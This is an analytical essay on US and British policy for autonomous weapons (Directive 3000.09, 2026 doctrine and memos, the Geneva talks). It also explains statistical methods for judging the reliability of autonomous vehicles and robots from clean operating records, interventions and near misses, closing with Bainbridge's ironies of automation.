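Just Security describes the Altius drones of Anduril, an American arms company, as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision to engage. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, even if operators routinely approve each engagement. But the definition of the semi-autonomous exemption depends on modes in which a weapon is "intended" to function autonomously, so a developer has some room to argue that a technical ability is not an intended mode.

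### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has no general requirement for a human in the loop, and it permits a weapon to select and strike a target that nobody has approved. With senior approval, it also permits a weapon that no operator can stop once it is active.

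Human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where to activate a weapon, against what and for how long. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. This resembles the "boxed autonomy" that Amoroso and Tamburrini described, with the commander setting the limits.

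The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's environment. This is reasonable up to a point, since a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less human attention per shot than a drone that looks for vehicles in a town. But a developer can't test a weapon against an undefined term, so in practice the standard depends on who reviews the weapon and how thoroughly.

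### Tests and approvals

The directive requires testing for every weapon within its scope, including weapons that don't need senior review. The tests must be realistic and cover enemies who adapt, for example by using decoys after seeing how the weapon picks targets. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data.

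Software updates require further tests. Suppose a gun for shooting down drones has four operating states: search, track, fire and hold. An update adds a fifth, for tracking while the gun's vehicle moves. If the Pentagon's operational test office directs them to, testers must find out how the gun behaves in that state. If the update also lets the gun go straight from search to fire, the office may require new operational tests of the whole system, because the update has changed which states can follow which.

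The directive sets no pass mark for any of this, though it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The drafters add that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

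In addition to the tests, senior officials must approve the weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design and the plans, including a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. By then the military must have demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine allow appropriate judgment. It must also have monitoring that can identify changes in the environment, the input data or the way people use the weapon.

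Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks, if they select only materiel targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel targets only;
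- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

Phalanx fits the second group. The Pentagon uses "materiel" to mean equipment, including aircraft and ships, so the exemption probably still applies if the gun fires at a crewed aircraft. The third group is wider than it looks because it doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack. The Pentagon had few armed uncrewed vessels to defend when it wrote the exemption, but a larger uncrewed fleet would bring more weapons under it.

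In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't extend to the testing requirements.

### When a changed weapon needs a new review

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't specify how much change is too much, but a working group of officials advises on request.

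| Change | Does it require senior review? |
|---|---|
| Wider operating domain | Yes, if the new environment differs substantially from the approved one |
| More consequential actions | Yes, if the new missions or targets differ substantially, or if an exempt weapon starts to select people as targets |
| More weapons per operator | Not by itself |
| Later or rarer human involvement | Yes, if a semi-autonomous weapon gains an autonomous mode outside the exemptions, or an exempt weapon loses the supervisor its exemption requires |

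The third row has the same gap as the EU Machinery Regulation. If one operator supervises forty guns instead of four, the guns and their targets stay the same. The definition of operator-supervised refers to what the design allows, and every gun still has its stop button. An official could still argue that the guns no longer meet the definition because the operator can't stop an engagement in time.

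Britain's counterpart, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, not just in weapons, so it would apply to AI in the self-driving supply truck. The Ministry of Defence issued it in 2024 to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. It relies on named senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the organisation, and on assessments of ethical risk throughout a system's life. Since 2022, British policy has called it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase, like the American one, leaves open whether anyone must approve a particular strike.

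### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not publish a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to strike. Bloomberg's reporters read the document, and NDTV carried their account. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, where a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

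Directive 3000.09 already allowed weapons that act under human monitoring, so the doctrine does not newly permit them, but it shows that military planners expect such systems to spread into targeting more generally. It is unclear how far, because an "action" in targeting could be a strike or just an order for another drone to take a closer look. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That commitment goes beyond what the directive requires, so the Pentagon could drop it without amending the directive.

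Targeting software also shows a limit in the directive's scope. Suppose a program merges sensor data and proposes forty targets an hour, and an officer approves each one. The missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets, even though the program did most of the selecting. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating such software as a weapon system in its own right. The program would then have to go through the tests and legal reviews, whereas a review of the missile alone might never examine how the target list was produced.

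On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No new text appears to have been published by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum's aims could support either a looser or a stricter text. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for both faster adoption of AI and fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable".

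According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum also orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. In February the AI developer Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, had a dispute with the department over autonomous weapons and other issues. The company held that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In effect, it wanted a human in the loop where Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate judgment. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, so its refusal is useful evidence about reliability, but it is a weak form of control because the buyer can go to another supplier.

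Congress might write firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a section on autonomous weapons in the draft annual defence policy bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

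The supervision clause would change current policy, since Directive 3000.09 can permit weapons without a supervisor, but it wouldn't require anyone to approve each strike. The draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds. The draft binds the Pentagon only if Congress passes it. Jack Reed, one of the two senators behind most of the wording, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

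### Faster approvals

While Congress considered those conditions, the Pentagon was shortening its own procedures. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons and sensors for use against drones. ExecutiveGov summarises its rules:

- If another service or agency has already cleared a component, a configuration, a test result or a use case, approvers must use that documentation.
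- Once a system has passed a safety review for a given use, a service may order another only if a material change has introduced a new risk.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers issue interim or conditional approvals, and the longer-term paperwork follows.
- Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.

The memo speeds up the ordinary safety and legal reviews of counter-drone systems but does not change the rules for using them. This matters for autonomy because many of these systems are exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09, which leaves the ordinary reviews as the main checks before fielding. A jammer fits the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and a supervised gun that protects a base can fit the one for local defence.

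Reusing an approval makes sense when the conditions match. If the Army has measured how far a gun's shells travel, the Air Force gains little by measuring again. But the conditions also include bystanders. Suppose the Army cleared a gun at a desert base, and a commander facing the same drones wants to use it at a base beside an airport. The safety review ought to start again if the airport counts as a material change, but reviewers might not notice the change if they define the use case only as "defence of a base against small drones".

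Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that people also die if a drone gets through during a delay. Under his new directive, officials must treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version issued on 5 November requires them to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction also removed a line under which a deputy general counsel would have helped to coordinate a fielding review.

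Approvers should take delay into account, since those who answer only for accidents have a reason to wait too long. But the memo may lead them to approve requests too readily. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, while ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals. An official with doubts about a system can avoid the extra paperwork by granting an interim approval.

For drones and robots more broadly, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September to set up a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, said "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers and which it drops. They promised that nobody would declare the new systems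 "ready on paper".

That is a good answer to the complaint about the Nimrod safety case, which had looked complete on paper. But a competition mainly rewards hits. If a drone mistakes one ambulance in 500 for a military truck, a competition with no ambulances on the range won't reveal the error. Combat could reveal it, but only if someone reliable records what the drone struck, which is difficult behind enemy lines. Good results in Project Agincourt's trials would therefore be much better evidence that a weapon is effective than that it avoids hitting the wrong targets.

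Directive 3000.09 limits the testing of autonomous weapons in combat. It defines fielding as operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A weapon that needs senior review must therefore have both approvals before its first operational use, unless it has a waiver. This could soon affect the Army, which wants to field systems including "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The exemptions for local defence will not cover such weapons if they select their own targets when attacking.

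West and Strasiser set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the first commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, they expect Hegseth to delegate the authority he already has.

In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

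Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The answers about monitoring still matter because any autonomous weapon that goes to senior review must have a monitoring regime before it is fielded. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February.

### Geneva and the case for a binding rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding instrument by 2026. In September 2026 the expert group in Geneva had a draft, but the American and Russian delegations had several passages deleted in the final stage. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post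 report, says the deleted text included a requirement that a human verify an AI-selected target before a strike, requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethical considerations.

The loss of the last two adverbs is surprising because, under Directive 3000.09, weapons should function as anticipated, and "reliable" is among the directive's principles. A government may accept a standard in its own policy, where it can grant waivers, but refuse to make it an obligation to other states. The draft was meant for the convention's review conference in November. The convention works by consensus, and any new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

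Supporters of binding limits want different rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use, and to require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene. Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned on the subject since 2012, wants a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control". One of its main arguments is that if a weapon picks a target that its commander neither chose nor could have foreseen, it may be impossible to hold anyone criminally liable for the deaths.

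The US government holds that one fixed degree of human control would be wrong for many situations. If a sailor had to verify each incoming missile before a ship's Phalanx gun fired, some missiles would hit the ship. A drone that needs an operator's approval is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. The commander who activates a weapon is responsible for that decision, just as an artillery officer is responsible for a barrage without seeing every shell land.

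The missile example counts against requiring a human check in every case, but only weakly against the Red Cross proposal, which could allow a supervised gun that fires at missiles over the sea. The artillery comparison is also imperfect, because a shell goes roughly where the officer aimed it, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose among objects the commander didn't know were there. Tight limits on area and time reduce that difference, and both sides accept such limits in some form. They disagree mostly about whether other states should be able to hold a military to them.

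They also disagree about how useful a human check is. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target once in 100 selections. If a person checks its choices and catches 80% of the mistakes, the error rate falls to one in 500. If that person approves nearly everything and catches only 5%, the rate falls to about one in 105, and the check still takes time and needs a radio link. A treaty that merely required a person to press a button would permit either result.

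Enforcement is the hardest problem for a binding rule. An inspector who examines a drone like the Altius can't tell from its airframe whether an operator has to approve each strike, because that may depend on a software setting or a standing order. Records of each target selection and approval would help, and the Senate committee's draft would require American weapons to record how they select targets. But the Pentagon would keep those records, and few armed forces would show theirs to an enemy.

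## How much operating experience is enough

Warehouses log picks, and truck fleets log miles. A log without failures is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence when it is long and the machine often faced situations in which it could have failed.

### The bound after a clean record

Suppose that a machine has the same small probability *p* of failing in every unit of operation, which may be a mile, an hour or a pick. If failures in different units are independent, the probability of getting through *n* units without a failure is

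$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A machine with a high *p* would be unlikely to manage a long clean run. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

$$p_{\max} = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 units of operation without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000. A machine with a higher rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such trials. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, and the machine and its operating domain have not changed.

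A warehouse that wants its picking arm to damage fewer than 1 item in 10,000 needs about 30,000 picks in a row without damage, which takes 50 hours at 600 picks an hour. If the arm damages one item, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the warehouse needs about 47,000 picks in total, or 79 hours. An arm that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing the original test of 30,000 picks without damage. An arm with a tenth of that damage rate has about a 74% chance, so a supplier needs an arm that damages far fewer items than the target allows to be likely to pass.

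Fifty hours is not long, but the assumptions behind that figure can fail in ordinary ways. If 20,000 of the picks were the same shampoo bottle, the warehouse has mostly repeated one easy test, which provides little evidence about the wine glasses that arrive before Christmas. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines vehicles whose successive miles may not be independent. In its calculations, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

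Operating experience also has to be counted in units that each give the system a real opportunity to fail. To rule out that a drone mistakes 1 in 500 ambulances for military trucks, testers would need about 1,500 encounters with ambulances without a mistake, however many flying hours that took.

For trucks, deaths matter most, but they are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that. If the human rate were 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 200 million miles.

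Aurora said on 8 October 2026 that it had completed more than 500,000 driverless miles since its launch, according to Financial Express. If nobody died in a crash during those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 600 per 100 million miles, or 550 times the human rate, though this is not an estimate of how dangerous the trucks are. Half a million miles barely distinguishes a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, which would have had a 99.5% chance of no deaths, from one ten times as deadly, which would have had a 95% chance.

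The human benchmark is rough as well. It includes motorcycles and every kind of road, whereas Aurora's trucks mostly use interstates, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. A fairer benchmark could be lower, and the required mileage higher. The human death rate also changes over time, and in the US it has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

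The 275 million miles covers only the easiest case, in which the fleet has no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion.

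A bigger fleet gathers evidence faster, but it also exposes more people to risk before its safety is known. Aurora aims to have more than 30,000 trucks on the road by 2030. If each drove 200,000 miles a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about 17 days. At the human rate, crashes involving those trucks would kill about 65 people a year. Aurora would also have to decide to deploy the fleet before it had the evidence meant to inform that decision. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot studies, other kinds of testing, and regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in.

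Aviation engineers had met the same problem long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

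The two NASA researchers also tested a popular workaround. Programmers repeatedly find a bug, fix it and measure the new failure rate, then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six measurements. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The forecast also assumes that the trend from six easy bugs would continue for all the harder ones.

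Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system may meet an extreme requirement without anyone being able to demonstrate that it does. In a 2011 retrospective, they recalled writing the paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems.

Even the pallet truck's scanner and brakes, which are allowed at most one dangerous failure per million hours, are hard to verify by operation alone. Doing so would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or ten years for fifty trucks each running 6,000 hours a year. The manufacturer therefore has to rely mainly on the known failure rates of components and on an analysis of how they fail together.

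### Combining prior evidence with miles

The 3/*n* bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the first mile. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as the truck operates. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new truck, and if the truck has never failed, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

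Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor only has to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most ε". The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim. For a fleet without deaths, that worst case puts 90% of the probability at ε and the other 10% just above the claimed limit *p*, where an unacceptable fleet is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. With initial confidence θ and *n* clean miles, the confidence in the claim becomes

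$$C = \frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}}$$

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with only 10% initial confidence needs 476 million.

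The prior accounts for almost all of the reduction in required miles. In the favourable case, driving 69 million miles raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. By the same formula, Aurora's 500,000 miles would raise it only to about 90.05%. The argument over whether such a vehicle is safe enough is therefore mostly about whether the initial 90% confidence is justified.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems could support that figure. A separate device that brings the vehicle to a safe stop needn't use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. They can also look at how many earlier systems, verified in the same way, turned out to have no safety faults. But a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one is about one death in 9 billion miles, and no earlier self-driving truck has a record nearly long enough to check that. The 90%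 would remain a judgement that the company has to defend in its safety case. One of the researchers behind the method accepts in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

The method looks more practical for industrial vehicles. If an assessor is 90% confident that a yard vehicle fails at most once in 10,000 miles and wants to claim at most one failure in 1,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough. The 3/*n* bound would require about 3,000. An operator with several years of records from similar vehicles could also check whether the initial confidence was reasonable.

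The conservative method is strict after a fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that a vehicle causes at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. After one death, a conventional Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles in total to support the claim, while the conservative one requires 3.88 billion, even with the 90% prior. A developer who attributes a fatal crash to bad luck would need to do much more driving to support that explanation.

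### What an update or a new route does to the evidence

Aurora changed its system while accumulating its 500,000 driverless miles. Jacobs counted four major software releases from April 2025 to early 2026, and the trucks it launched in July 2026 also have new hardware. FreightWaves reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, so the new trucks can have driven only about 60,000 of the 500,000. If we count only those miles, the bound rises from 600 to about 5,000 deaths per 100 million miles.

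*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests count as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. The rule makes particular sense for machine learning, because retraining a vision system to recognise traffic cones can also change how it recognises cyclists. With ordinary code, engineers can often trace a change to a few functions.

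But applying the rule to every small change would throw away a lot of useful experience. An assessor often has good reason to think that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, and conservative Bayesian inference can take that belief into account. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that has completed the 69 million miles and then gets new software or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the change makes the vehicle no less safe, it needs no further miles. It needs another 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

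The last figure is oddly high, at more than twice what the original vehicle needed. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that the original was far safer than human drivers. The assessor has no such direct confidence in the new version, only 80% confidence that it is no worse than the original. If the company can argue directly that the new version is safe, it may do better to assess that version from the beginning.

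*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged vehicle that has driven through autumn and winter. The assessor is 90% confident that it will be no less safe in spring and summer, because hazardous conditions fall from 14% of driving scenarios to 9%. Even so, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so ten thousand winter scenarios would replace fewer than 1,200.

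That example goes from harder conditions to easier ones. Aurora mostly expanded in the opposite direction, from daytime to night and from one Texas highway to much longer routes. An assessor would find it harder to argue that night driving is no more dangerous than day driving, so the daytime miles should count for less when assessing night driving.

A steady trend of improvement doesn't prove that the latest version of a system is safe. Even if ten updates in a row made a truck safer, the eleventh could introduce a serious fault, and a forecast based on the trend would not reflect it until the truck failed. The forecast is therefore least reliable for the latest version, which is the only one being considered for launch.

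How much a company can relearn between updates depends on which event it counts. The table assumes either one picking arm or 200 trucks that each drive 200,000 miles a year, and it assumes that no event of the listed kind occurs. The road benchmarks come from Kalra and Paddock.

| Event | Benchmark | Clean operation needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 1 in 10,000 picks | 30,000 picks | 50 hours |
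| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | About 2 weeks |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About 5 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | About 7 years |

A warehouse could retrain its robot arm every month and repeat the whole test each time. A truck company that updates its software every three months could, at best, check crash and injury rates for each version. It would never drive enough miles on one version to get a useful estimate of the death rate from those miles alone.

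### What an intervention hides

All these calculations assume that the company can see the failures, which it often can't when a supervisor is aboard. If a safety driver brakes because the truck is heading for a stopped car, there is no crash, and nobody finds out whether the truck would have braked half a second later.

A safety record from supervised driving measures the truck and its safety driver together. Suppose that a truck would cause a serious crash every 100,000 miles without supervision, and that its safety driver prevents 95% of them. Together they have one serious crash every 2 million miles. If the company removes the driver because of that record, serious crashes become 20 times as frequent.

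Developers try to work out what would have happened without the driver's intervention by replaying the event in simulation. They take the log from the moments before the intervention, remove the driver's braking or steering, and let the truck's software continue. The simulation has to include other road users, who may react to what the truck does. The developers then check whether the simulated truck hits anything, and how hard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how Schwall and colleagues at Waymo used this method to reconstruct trajectories from driving on public roads and model how others might have responded.

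Replaying each takeover to see whether it prevented a crash is much better than counting all interventions as failures or counting none. Suppose a fleet has 40 takeovers and no crashes in a million supervised miles. If none of the takeovers prevented a crash, the 95% upper bound on the truck's crash rate without a supervisor is 3 per million miles. If all 40 did, the bound is about 52. If replay shows that two did, it is about 6.3.

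But the last figure depends on how the simulation models other motorists. Suppose a car is crossing the truck's lane 100 metres ahead when the safety driver brakes. At 65 miles an hour, the truck would have reached the car in about 3.4 seconds without braking. If the simulated motorist takes three seconds to clear the lane, the replay shows a near miss, and if it takes four, a crash. The log doesn't show which is right, because the real motorist was reacting to a braking truck. If wrong assumptions like this make the simulation miss four crashes, then six of the 40 takeovers were necessary instead of two, and the bound nearly doubles to 11.8.

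A second difficulty is that once the simulated truck departs from its recorded path, the recorded camera images no longer show what it would have seen. The developer has to generate new images or give the software the positions of objects directly. If the software originally failed because of glare on a lens and the simulator gives it a perfect list of nearby cars, the replay may remove the fault that caused the intervention.

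Replay also starts from events in which somebody intervened. It misses dangerous moments that neither the truck nor the driver detected, and that ended well by luck, unless engineers search the rest of the log for them.

The same problem affects a runtime monitor, a simpler mechanism that overrides the main software near a set limit. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Researchers can check this in a simulator by running the controller without the monitor, recording the accident, and then running it again with the monitor on, but they cannot let an accident happen on a public road to make the same comparison.

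Salako and Muhammad also found that a log that records failures without their type can lead to overconfidence, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. A monitor can brake for nothing or fail to brake for a real danger, and four errors of the first kind are very different evidence from four of the second. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that each event is labelled correctly, so doubts about the replay add to this problem.

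### Intervention rate as a criterion

Without the replay, the intervention rate has three serious weaknesses as a condition for removing the supervisor. Companies are tempted to rely on it because it is available from the first week, it usually falls, and a threshold such as one intervention per 50,000 miles is easy to explain.

The intervention rate depends on how cautious and attentive the supervisors are. Suppose a truck makes ten dangerous errors every 100,000 miles. A nervous safety driver catches nine of them and takes over needlessly 20 times, for a total of 29 interventions. A relaxed driver catches five and takes over needlessly twice, for a total of seven. The truck's intervention rate looks about four times better with the relaxed driver, even though that driver missed five dangerous errors and the nervous driver missed only one.

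Zhao and colleagues give a reason to expect this shift over time. As the software improves, drivers trust it more and may pay less attention, so they become less likely to step in when they should. A company that rewards a low intervention rate could make this worse without meaning to.

Easy routes lower the rate too. Suppose a truck needs one intervention every 1,000 miles on city streets and one every 20,000 on the highway. If 10% of its miles are on city streets, it has about 14.5 interventions per 100,000 miles. On longer hauls, with 2% of its miles on city streets, it has about 6.9. The rate more than halves with the same software because more of the miles are on the highway. Any company that moves from short routes to long ones, as Aurora did, should therefore report intervention rates for city streets and highways separately.

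The number of interventions a company reports also depends on what it counts as one. It could leave out planned handovers at the edge of the operating domain, or cases where a remote assistant gives advice and the truck carries it out by itself. When a company moves its supervisors from the cab to a remote desk, many takeovers may become requests for help and disappear from the count. Outsiders can't correct for this if the company keeps its definitions private.

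The takeover rate is still useful. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's takeovers and concluded that forecasts from these models could help to plan tests. A sudden rise after an update is also a reason to pause and investigate. And a high rate of *necessary* interventions is strong evidence against removing the supervisor. Human drivers have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles, so a truck whose supervisor has to prevent a crash every 50,000 miles is not ready to run unsupervised, however much its rate has improved. A low rate can't show that a truck is ready unless somebody has checked what the supervisors missed.

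### Less severe events and near misses

Counting non-fatal crashes gives an answer much sooner. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list post on the RAND report, argued that crashes might be the better measure because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. From the report's graph, Bishop estimated that about a million miles would be needed, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions, equally often, as the human-driven fleet they are compared with.

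Aurora's 500,000 miles are not enough even for this easier test. With no crashes, they would support an upper bound of about 600 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 190 reported crashes for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that including unreported crashes raises the human rate to 382. If Aurora records even minor crashes, 382 is the fairer comparison, and about 785,000 crash-free miles would meet it.

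A low crash rate still doesn't establish a low death rate. Human drivers have roughly 174 reported crashes for every death, but self-driving software may have a different ratio. It could avoid nearly all the small collisions that people cause while parking or following too closely, yet occasionally fail to brake and hit a stationary vehicle at full speed. Its crash rate would then be low, though its crashes would be far more likely to be fatal. For trucks, Bishop's point about seat belts is also weaker, because many of the people at risk are in much lighter vehicles or on foot.

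Near misses are more frequent than crashes. A company can log hard braking, small gaps to other vehicles, or moments when a collision was less than two seconds away. These records help engineers find faults before anyone gets hurt, and the company can collect them while a supervisor is still aboard. Estimating a crash rate from them is harder because it requires a stable ratio of near misses to crashes. If there could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 near misses per crash, 20 near misses would correspond to between 0.02 and 2 expected crashes.

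Near misses are better suited to disproving a claim in a safety case. If the claim is that vehicles always leave at least a metre of clearance, a single logged pass at half a metre disproves it, however few miles the fleet has driven.

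## Experiments on human supervisors

Experiments can record every dangerous error that a supervisor misses, because the experimenters decide when the machine fails. No complete record exists for vehicles on the road. The experimental results suggest that people are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, especially when they have other tasks. They cope better when the machine alerts them that it needs help, but not when too many machines do so at once.

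### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate a task partly because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the parts that are too difficult or unexpected to program. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by practising, and operators get less practice once the system does the routine work. A more reliable system reduces that practice further, and the failures that remain are more unusual.

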